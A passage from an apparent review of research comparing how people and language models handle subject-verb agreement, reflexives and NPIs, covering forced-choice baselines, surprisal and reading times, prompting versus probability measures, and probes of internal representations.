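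Reflexive pronouns seem to mislead people less than agreement or NPIs do. Phillips et al. (2011) survey grammatical illusions and list agreement and NPIs among the dependencies that fool people, and reflexives among those where readers follow the constraints. The 2018 LSTM, by contrast, usually matched the reflexive to a noun inside a relative clause.

### People's scores on the 2018 sentences

For the human baseline, Marvin and Linzen recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each of 76 pairs, participants saw both sentences at once and chose the more acceptable one. They were told to aim for accuracy, not speed.

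People chose correctly in 96% of simple agreement pairs, 94% of pairs with short coordination, and 82% to 88% of pairs in the five long conditions. Goldberg's table of the same results lists 82% for short coordination, which is the original figure for long coordination. Inside object relative clauses, people scored 78% and the LSTM 84%. When these clauses omitted "that", people scored 79% and the LSTM 71%.

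This method, called forced choice, measures whether people can find the better sentence when they can compare the two and reread them. It doesn't measure how often they would make the error when speaking or notice it when reading normally. It resembles full-sentence scoring of a model, except that people can focus on the one word that differs. People can also lose concentration. Someone who guesses on 8% of the pairs and gets the rest right will score about 96%, so people's few mistakes on simple pairs may have little to do with grammar.

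The human scores also depend on which participants the researchers counted. Marvin and Linzen excluded 16 people who made more than one error on ten simple agreement pairs, which helps to explain the 96%. The human scores are also less precise than the models' because the human experiment had only ten pairs for each combination of singular and plural nouns, while the models processed thousands.

*BLiMP* shows that the human baseline depends on how the same set of answers is scored. The majority of its twenty judges chose the intended answer 96.4% of the time, but individual judges did so only 88.6% of the time. Warstadt and colleagues compared the models with the lower figure, which they call a conservative measure. GPT-2 scored 81.5%, about 7 points below individual judges and 15 below the majority.

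Random lapses can't explain all the individual errors. If each judge had an independent 88.6% chance of being right on every pair, a majority of twenty would be right more than 99.9% of the time. The errors must therefore cluster on particular pairs, which are either hard for most people or poorly constructed. The majority vote is better for checking whether the test's answers are right, and the individual score is better for estimating how one speaker would do.

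### Similar scores from different errors

Two averages can be similar even when the patterns behind them are opposite. The table breaks down the percentage correct inside object relative clauses, for sentences with animate subjects and the word "that".

| Example | People | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| The author that the minister likes/*like laughs | 94 | 73 |
| The author that the ministers like/*likes laughs | 72 | 91 |
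| The authors that the minister likes/*like laugh | 73 | 81 |
| The authors that the ministers like/*likes laugh | 76 | 87 |

People did best on the combination where the LSTM did worst. Marvin and Linzen suggest that people confuse the two subjects, as readers of "The drivers who the runner wave" seem to have done, whereas interference in the networks depends more on which noun is near the verb. They did not expect people to score only 76% when both subjects were plural, and confusing the subjects cannot explain that score, since either noun then gives the right verb.

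A similar error rate in a model and in people is weak evidence that they use a similar mechanism. When both score near 100%, it is hardly evidence at all, because any adequate mechanism would produce that result. The evidence is stronger if the model's errors rise and fall in the same conditions as people's, and strongest if those conditions include cases where two possible mechanisms predict different errors.

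To compare people's errors with networks', Linzen and Leonard gave 384 people sentence beginnings from a 1992 psychology experiment and asked them to choose "is" or "are". One group saw the words flash by and had a second and a half to answer. A second group revealed the words at their own pace but had the same time to answer, and a third had no time limit. The researchers thought that people under time pressure might fall back on word order and make errors more like the networks'. People with no limit made somewhat fewer errors, but the pattern of errors was the same in all three groups.

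People and the LSTMs both made more errors when the second noun differed in number from the subject, particularly when the subject was singular and the second noun was plural. Some theories explain this asymmetry by assuming that plural nouns carry a special feature that can spread to the subject. The LSTMs had no such feature built in, so the frequencies of singular and plural nouns in ordinary text may be enough to produce the asymmetry.

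After beginnings with a relative clause, such as "The demo tape that promoted the rock singers", people chose the wrong verb 22.6% of the time, and the larger LSTMs had almost the same error rate, 24%, in their worst condition. When a prepositional phrase replaced the relative clause, as in "The demo tape from the popular rock singers", people made slightly more errors but the LSTMs made far fewer.

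A second experiment used sentence beginnings like "The bird that ate the worms near the trees", with each noun either singular or plural. People's errors depended on whether "worms" was singular or plural, but whether "trees" was singular or plural made no significant difference. The LSTMs also made few errors when only "trees" was plural, but two plural nouns caused more errors than one, which did not happen with people.

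The networks' sensitivity to "worms" could have two causes, because "worms" is both the noun nearer the subject and the noun inside the relative clause. Earlier research had found that nouns near the subject interfere most in people. Linzen and Leonard tested the LSTMs on the reverse order, as in "The bird near the trees that eats the worms". The error rate more than doubled, and the networks still ignored "trees", so the relative clause mattered to their errors, not closeness to the subject. Linzen and Leonard conclude that in the original order the networks were "similar to humans, but for the wrong reason". The networks had been trained to predict verb number, so the experiment does not show whether ordinary language models make the same errors.

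### Reading times and surprisal

A score that counts right and wrong choices doesn't measure how strongly a model prefers the grammatical sentence. A wrong verb that is 0.1 bits more surprising than the right one counts the same as one that is 10 bits more surprising. In 2021, Wilcox and colleagues compared the size of this difference in surprise with the size of people's reactions, using sixteen suites of 20 to 25 items. Eleven of the suites test agreement, reflexives or NPIs with a distracting phrase in between.

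Participants built each sentence by repeatedly choosing between the next word and a distractor. At the critical word, the distractor was a made-up word, so the right answer was clear even in ungrammatical sentences. Thirty people responded to each item, and the researchers counted how often the average response was faster in the grammatical version.

By this measure people and models did about equally well, and GPT-2's scores across the suites correlated with people's at 0.71. But people's scores were generally lower than in the 2018 forced-choice test. They were at or below chance on agreement across an object relative clause and on three of the four reflexive suites, where people were slow to accept singular pronouns. The low reflexive scores make it less certain that people are immune to interference with reflexives. People did better than the models at telling a correctly placed "no"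 from a misplaced one before "any" or "ever".

To compare the sizes of the effects, the researchers relied on the finding that reading time rises by a roughly constant amount for each bit of surprisal:

predicted slowdown = milliseconds per bit × difference in surprisal

Each additional bit of surprisal from GPT-2 was estimated to slow people down by 12 milliseconds. If the wrong verb is 5 bits more surprising than the right one, or 32 times less probable, the predicted slowdown is 60 milliseconds. Averaged over the sixteen suites, people slowed down by 95 milliseconds more than GPT-2's surprisals predicted, and by 107 to 126 milliseconds more than the other three models predicted. GPT-2's predicted effects would have had to be about four times as large to fall within the human range on 90% of the tests.

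Models and people can agree on which version of a sentence is worse but differ on how much worse it is. The models' shortfall in predicting how much people slow down was generally smaller for agreement, reflexives and NPIs than for other constructions, perhaps because distracting nouns weaken people's reactions too. The rest of the slowdown might come from a separate process of repairing the sentence, which surprisal does not measure. Wilcox and colleagues think a model that considered fewer possible analyses of a sentence at once might also close the gap.

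### Sentences without meaning

The accuracy of people and LSTMs had fallen by similar amounts on Italian nonce sentences. *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences* (Lasri, Seminck and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison in English between 270 people and BERT. It used nine of Marvin and Linzen's agreement constructions, each with 30 meaningful pairs and 30 meaningless ones, such as "The admissions sing/*sings".

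BERT and people both did worse on meaningless sentences, especially those with an attractor. BERT's scores on the nine constructions accounted for 61% of the variation in people's scores on meaningful sentences and 65% on meaningless ones, though these figures are rough because there were only nine constructions. People also lost accuracy on complex sentences without an attractor, such as those where the tested verb is inside a relative clause. BERT lost accuracy mostly on sentences with an attractor, and lost more on them than people did.

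BERT's larger drops in score may come partly from the study's design. The researchers removed sentences with "is" and "are" from the meaningful pairs that people judged, but scored BERT on the whole 2018 set. If those easier verbs raised BERT's score on meaningful sentences, the drop to meaningless ones would look larger than it was.

Attraction in people does not require meaning. In *Hierarchical structure and memory mechanisms in agreement attraction*, Franck and Wagers (2020) found it in jabberwocky, which keeps the grammatical words and endings of a sentence but replaces the rest with invented words. A model that makes attraction errors in nonsense is therefore similar to people in that respect, though it may make many more of them.

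### Instructions, examples and nested clauses

In the title of their 2021 paper, Lakretz and colleagues say that transformers perform below chance on nested clauses, "unlike humans". However, the human scores came from their earlier experiment in Italian, while the GPT-2 models were tested in English. GPT-2's errors also partly resembled people's. The models favoured plural verbs in English, and an Italian LSTM favoured singular ones. In each language, the favoured form is the one without special marking, and people have a related bias in both.

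Lampinen had a different objection to the comparison, according to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*. The people had received instructions before the task, but the models had received no prompt. Lampinen therefore later tested versions of the language model Chinchilla with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, this time with prompts. With only two example sentences in the prompt, even the smaller version did at least as well as people, and better on the more complex nested sentences. Lampinen noted that the two examples contained less information than the instructions people had received.

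The objection applies to other human baselines too. Marvin and Linzen's instructions included a worked example that compared "The dogs in the park are happy" with the same sentence using "is", which has the structure of one of their test conditions. Lasri and colleagues gave participants three practice items with feedback. The models in both studies received no worked example or practice items. But Wagers and colleagues' readers slowed down at agreement errors without any instructions about grammar, so people's sensitivity to these errors does not depend on being told what to look for.

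Examples in a prompt can show a model what the task is, as instructions do for people, or they can supply a pattern that the model copies without having learned it in training. The score without examples is more relevant to what a model has learned from ordinary text, because predicting the next word is the task it was trained on. For testing whether a model can handle nested clauses at all, the score with examples is the fairer comparison with people who have been given instructions.

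A model that scores higher than people may also be using a different mechanism. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* reports an argument by Oh and Linzen that current models surpass people on most linguistic tasks because they have perfect access to a long stretch of preceding text. People have limited memory, so they find a dependency harder to process as the material inside it grows longer and more complex. A language model that makes no errors on deeply nested clauses is better than people at grammar but poorly represents how they read.

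## What sentence probabilities and direct judgements show about grammar

Most of the results so far rest on the same inference. A model gives "The author laughs" a higher probability than "*The author laugh", and researchers conclude that it has learned something about agreement. The inference has three premises:

1. The two sentences differ only in that one is grammatical and the other is not.
2. If a model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, the reason must therefore be what it has learned about grammar.
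3. If it does so on many such pairs, it has learned a rule.

The two sentences in a pair never differ only in grammaticality, because changing a word always changes something else. "Laugh" and "laughs" differ in frequency, for example, and "laugh" is also a noun. Such differences are usually small in agreement pairs, but in Marvin and Linzen's NPI pairs the difference between "no students" and "most students" could decide the result. Warstadt and colleagues accept sentence probability as a stand-in for acceptability only if a test controls for length and vocabulary. BLiMP does this imperfectly because it measures length in vocabulary entries. It counts "visit" and "drop by" as one entry each, so some pairs differ in length by a word. The extra word generally appears at random in the grammatical or the ungrammatical sentence, so it adds noise to a score but little bias.

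### What each scoring method counts

Even in a well-matched pair, a higher probability for the whole sentence may not come from the word that makes the difference. The gap between the two sentences has three parts:

log P(grammatical) − log P(ungrammatical) = gap before the critical word + gap at the critical word + gap after it

Full-sentence scoring adds up all three gaps, while one-prefix and two-prefix scoring keep only the gap at the critical word. In the invented example "The cats are/*is numerous", full-sentence scoring hides the model's agreement error because a gap of +3.3 bits at "numerous" outweighs a gap of −1 bit at the verb. The later gap is hard to interpret. The model may have registered the ungrammatical verb after reading "is", or "numerous" may just often follow "are" in ordinary text.

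Warstadt and colleagues compared the three methods on the parts of BLiMP that suit more than one of them. They kept full-sentence scoring because it works for every set and the averages were similar. But Transformer-XL did much worse with full-sentence scoring on subject-verb agreement, determiner-noun agreement and the structural tests of reflexives, while GPT-2 did better with it on the structural reflexive tests. The choice of method can therefore change how far apart two models appear on reflexives, even if it barely affects their overall scores.

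### From many pairs to a rule

A high score on a thousand pairs shows that a model has learned a rule only if no simpler preference gives the same answers. Warstadt and colleagues illustrate this problem with question-like clauses. In "Brett knew what/*that many waiters find", the verb "find" has no object, so the clause needs "what". In "Brett knew that/*what many waiters find keys", "find" already has an object, so the clause needs "that". The models they tested mostly succeeded on the second kind of pair and failed on the first. A general preference for "that" would produce this pattern, so the successes are not evidence that the models had linked "what" to the missing object.

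Agreement tests avoid this problem if they include every combination of singular and plural nouns, but they can still cover too few words. GPT-2's accuracy fell when Newman and colleagues tested it on hundreds of verbs instead of a few. Warstadt and colleagues thought it unlikely that GPT-2 could approach human accuracy on agreement without some general concept of number, but they wanted other evidence, such as tests with invented words. Yu and colleagues later found that GPT-2 handled the invented noun "wug" about as well as real nouns after five example sentences.

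### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues, who also argue against probability thresholds, give a formal account of when the inference from probability to grammar is sound. It begins with how sentences get into a body of text. A writer has a message to express and usually expresses it grammatically, but occasionally makes an error. The probability of a string of words s is then

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

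where the sum runs over all messages m and both values of g, which is 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if not. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that each message has exactly one grammatical wording. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" therefore count as two messages, although they describe the same event.

They also assume that errors are rare, about equally likely for every message, and usually small, so that a faulty string resembles the intended one. Let ε be the chance of an error and K the number of different errors a writer could make at one step. Then, approximately,

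P(grammatical string) ≈ P(its message)

P(ungrammatical string) ≈ (ε / K) × P(messages whose correct wording is one error away)

If both strings express the same message, the message's probability cancels out and the grammatical string is about K/ε times as probable, or 2,000 times if, for example, ε = 0.01 and K = 20. If the ungrammatical string suggests a different message, it can still be more probable, but only if its message is more than K/ε times as probable as the grammatical string's message.

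Their worked example combines "the" or "a" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges". Three of the eight strings are grammatical. The probabilities in the table are invented, based on assumed values of 1/2,000 for ε/K and message probabilities of 10⁻⁸ (the moon), 10⁻⁹ (a moon) and 10⁻¹² (several moons).

| String | Grammatical strings one swap away | Approximate probability |
|---|---|---|
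| The moon emerges | A moon emerges | 10⁻⁸ |
| A moon emerges | The moon emerges | 10⁻⁹ |
| The moons emerge | none | 10⁻¹² |
| *The moon emerge | The moon emerges, The moons emerge | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| *The moons emerges | The moon emerges, The moons emerge | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| *A moon emerge | A moon emerges | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| *A moons emerge | The moons emerge | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| *A moons emerges | A moon emerges | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |

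"The moon emerges" is 2,000 times as probable as "*The moon emerge", as it should be. But "*The moon emerge" is five times as probable as the grammatical "The moons emerge", because people usually talk about one moon. GPT-2 also gives "*The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". This is not necessarily an agreement error, since the probabilities may only reflect how rarely people mention several moons.

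The paper counts seven minimal pairs in this example by pairing each grammatical string with every ungrammatical string a single swap away. One of them is "The moons emerge" with "*The moon emerge". This pair fits poorly with the paper's formal definition, which requires the ungrammatical string to be very probably an attempt at the same message, because "*The moon emerge" is far more likely to be a failed attempt at "The moon emerges". A single swap is therefore not enough to make a fair pair, and an agreement test that compares whole sentences is safer if it changes the verb and keeps the subject the same.

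The assumption that errors are equally likely for every message is doubtful for some sentences in this report. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, compare "*The key to the cabinets are on the table" with a grammatical sentence about a key too rusted to fit the keyhole. They argue that the ungrammatical sentence is almost certainly more likely in real use, because the error is common and people rarely write about rusted keys. Attractors make errors more likely, so the expected gap in probability between the right and the wrong verb is smaller in sentences that contain them.

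When the message is the same, the wrong verb can be more probable than the right one only if writers get it wrong more often than right. Bock and Miller's speakers made an agreement error in 50 of 320 responses (16%) after beginnings like "The key to the cabinets". A model that copied them exactly would still give the right verb the higher probability every time. The 2018 LSTM chose the right verb only 8% of the time after a singular subject and a plural noun in a prepositional phrase, so it was not just reproducing human errors.

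### Testing the account on 280,000 pairs

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions. In matched pairs, the log probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences should be positively correlated, because both depend on the same message. The gap between them should correlate with the gap in people's ratings of the two sentences. Grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from a mixed pool should overlap in probability, because their messages differ. The first two correlations should weaken as the paired sentences differ more in meaning.

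They tested the first prediction on BLiMP, three other English datasets and two Chinese ones. One of the English datasets has a plausible half and an implausible half, so not all the messages were likely. The English models were the smallest GPT-2 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the Chinese models were a GPT-2 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They measured how closely the sentences in a pair matched in meaning by using a separate model to convert each sentence into a list of numbers, then taking the distance between the lists.

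The log probabilities of paired sentences correlated strongly in both languages, and the correlation generally fell as the distance in meaning grew. The strong correlation only weakly supports the account, because two sentences that share all but one word would have similar probabilities under almost any model, including an n-gram model. The decline with distance is more informative, though the distance also reflects how many words the sentences share.

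For the second prediction, they used ratings that earlier researchers had collected for example sentences from linguistics publications. The sentences in some of the original pairs had little in common. One pair matched a sentence about apples that fell a short way and were not badly bruised with "*The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". They therefore removed the quarter of the pairs whose wording differed most. In the rest, the models' probability gaps correlated with people's rating gaps in both languages. In English, the correlation weakened as the paired sentences differed more in meaning. This pattern was not clear in Chinese, where there were only 213 items and the model that measured meaning may have been worse.

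The mixed pools overlapped as predicted. Of the five scores tested, the two that averaged over sentence length separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences best, but still poorly.

A pair of sentences that differ in meaning can make a model seem worse or better at grammar than it is. Given "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "*He went to the store herself", a model may assign a higher probability to the ungrammatical sentence because "he" is much more common than "Cordelia". If the more common word were in the grammatical sentence instead, a model could pass without having learned anything about reflexives. Hu and colleagues think that tests with loosely matched pairs, including those of Vázquez Martínez and colleagues, may underestimate what models have learned. Those pairs come from linguistics publications and vary much more in structure than pairs built from templates, so choosing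 test material involves a trade-off between variety and control.

### Asking the model

People can say whether a sentence is grammatical, and so can a chatbot, but answering requires more than knowing the grammar. Hu and colleagues imagine a model trained on text that never contains the word "grammatical". It could learn the structure of English as well as any other model and still be unable to answer the question.

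Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested how well answers match probabilities. They used 345 pairs from the factorial test suites of 2020, converted to whole sentences, and 390 from BLiMP. The six models were three sizes of Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For "Every child has/*have studied", they compared four measurements:

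- the probabilities of the two sentences;
- a short question about each sentence ("Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?"), with the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the answer;
- the same request as an instruction to "a helpful writing assistant"; and
- a longer question, with the sentence further from the point where the model answers.

A second experiment put both sentences in one prompt and asked the model which was better, balancing their order so that always choosing the first gave no advantage. Two other experiments tested word prediction and plausibility.

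Direct probabilities were nearly always the most accurate measure. Models that did better than chance with prompts were more accurate when the prompt showed both sentences at once. The further the task and wording moved from next-word prediction, the less the prompted answers agreed with the probabilities. Part of the gap in the single-sentence experiment comes from its design, because the probability score compares two sentences while the prompt asks about one at a time. The experiment with both sentences in the prompt is a fairer comparison, and probabilities were still generally more accurate there.

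Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt does not prove that a model lacks a grammatical generalisation. They tested only three kinds of wording, gave the models no examples, and left out chat models, whose developer did not release their word probabilities. Prompts may be the only way to test such models. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) also compares answers to questions such as "Is the following sentence grammatically correct?" with probabilities on minimal pairs, and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

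### The dispute over 80 sentences

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) report the opposite case in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They asked three OpenAI models, davinci-002, davinci-003 and ChatGPT, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each of 80 sentences. The sentences covered eight phenomena, including attraction in agreement, reflexives and NPIs, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. The table shows the results as percentages. Its last two columns can be calculated from the other two because half of the sentences were grammatical.

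| Model | "Yes" answers | Correct overall | Correct on grammatical sentences | Correct on ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 60.0 | 59.0 | 69 | 49 |
| davinci-003 | 89.1 | 55.6 | 95 | 17 |
| ChatGPT | 75.0 | 57.0 | 82 | 32 |

The models judged most sentences grammatical. Davinci-003 accepted 95% of the grammatical sentences but also about 83% of the ungrammatical ones. The models did better than chance on ungrammatical sentences for only one phenomenon, agreement attraction. They were also inconsistent, and on average gave the less common of their two answers to a sentence 1.84 times out of ten. The 80 people who judged the same sentences were much more accurate on the ungrammatical ones. They also became more consistent with repetition, but the models did not.

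Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules. They anticipated the objection that a model might not understand the question, and replied that ChatGPT displays a warning when it cannot carry out a request, and none appeared. This reply is weak because a model can misunderstand a question and still answer it fluently. They also argued, more convincingly, that if critics can dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, no one can refute the claim that models have human-like language. Probability comparisons avoid that problem because models can fail them, and often have.

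Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, tested the same material with probabilities. They wrote a counterpart for each of the 80 sentences that differed only in the grammatical feature in question, and checked whether davinci-002 and davinci-003 gave the grammatical one the higher probability. Both models scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another and on which people scored 47.1% in the original study. The less surprising a sentence was relative to its counterpart, the more often people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models.

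They also questioned the answer key. Some participants accepted all the reflexive sentences, probably because the ones marked as errors use "themselves" to refer to one person, which many speakers allow. 43% of participants accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the key marks as ungrammatical.

Finally, they prompted the models again with the instructions that people had received, which were to answer C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards accepting sentences disappeared in every model except davinci-002. The two davinci models stayed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people. The same question can therefore give opposite results depending on the model and the answer format.

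In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that the new test was not a re-evaluation of their original study. Fewer than half of its sentences came from that study, and it replaced judgements of single sentences with comparisons between two. The surprisal cut-off that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences classified only 60% correctly for davinci-002 and 58% for davinci-003, about the same accuracy as the 2023 prompts. They also questioned a score in the new prompting data, where the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" was counted as correct.

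The account of messages and errors predicts that a cut-off will work poorly for sentences that express different things, so the poor result is little evidence about what the models had learned. But the objection about comparing like with like is fair, because people judged one sentence at a time and the models were shown to be accurate on pairs. The near-perfect pair scores therefore do not establish that models judge single sentences as people do. The evidence on that point is the repeated prompting, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people, and one badly scored reply does not overturn it. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) also concludes that the 2023 results need strong qualification.

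### Reading grammaticality from a model's internal values

In a third approach, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences using the model's internal values instead of its answers or probabilities. Wang and colleagues trained theirs on 50,000 sentences from news text and old books, along with a copy of each that they had damaged by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. The probe received the values at the end of each sentence in six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

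Although the training errors were much cruder than a wrong verb ending, the probe outperformed probabilities on BLiMP and two other English tests. It did worse than probabilities at telling plausible from implausible sentences, which suggests that it responds more to grammar than to meaning. It also transferred to other languages without further training. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, a random grammatical Swedish sentence outscored an ungrammatical one 66% of the time using probabilities and 83% using the probe. On Dutch minimal pairs, probabilities were more accurate than the probe in all four models tested (86% against 84% for that Gemma model). The probe's main advantage in other languages was in judging sentences from a mixed pool, where differences in meaning affect probability most.

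Li and Kim used an even simpler probe. They averaged the internal values of the grammatical sentences, μ₁, and of the ungrammatical ones, μ₀, and took the difference:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀

The probe labels a sentence x as grammatical if θ · x is above zero after the values are centred. The researchers fitted it 100 times, each time to 1,600 sentences. As a baseline, they fitted the same probe to shuffled labels. A probe counted as successful if it beat this baseline significantly and by at least 5 percentage points.

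In the first experiment, Li and Kim fitted probes to sentences from linguistics publications and tested them on BLiMP. The probes succeeded on from 13.4% of BLiMP's 67 sets in the smallest model to 94.0% in Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters. In a second experiment, probes fitted to one phenomenon often worked on others, so they were not simply detecting a feature of one template. As a check, Li and Kim fitted probes to the word just before the error, where the two sentences are still equally grammatical, and found no signal.

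The probe might still have been measuring probability, since grammatical sentences are usually more probable. To test this, the researchers fitted it to the least probable fifth of the grammatical sentences and the most probable fifth of the ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would learn to associate low probability with grammaticality and fail on new sentences. Accuracy fell by at most 3.19 points in any model, so the probes were mostly tracking something else. Accuracy was also about one point lower on average for sentences that made no sense.

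Li and Kim then gave the probe the same task as the standard test, choosing between the two sentences of each BLiMP pair. In the smallest models, the probe was as much as 13.4 points less accurate than comparing probabilities. Its relative accuracy improved with model size (the correlation with the logarithm of model size was 0.79), and in some larger models it was the more accurate method. The results also varied by construction. The probe did better on some BLiMP sets in nearly all models, while comparing probabilities did better on others.

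In larger models, comparing probabilities may therefore miss some of what the model represents about grammar. But the probe, unlike the probability comparison, is trained on 1,600 sentences labelled by linguists. The experiment with a small transformer trained on agreement also showed that information a probe can find does not necessarily affect which word the model predicts. Single sentences remain hard to classify even with a probe. In the five models with the strongest signals, successful probes classified English sentences correctly only 66.6% of the time on average.
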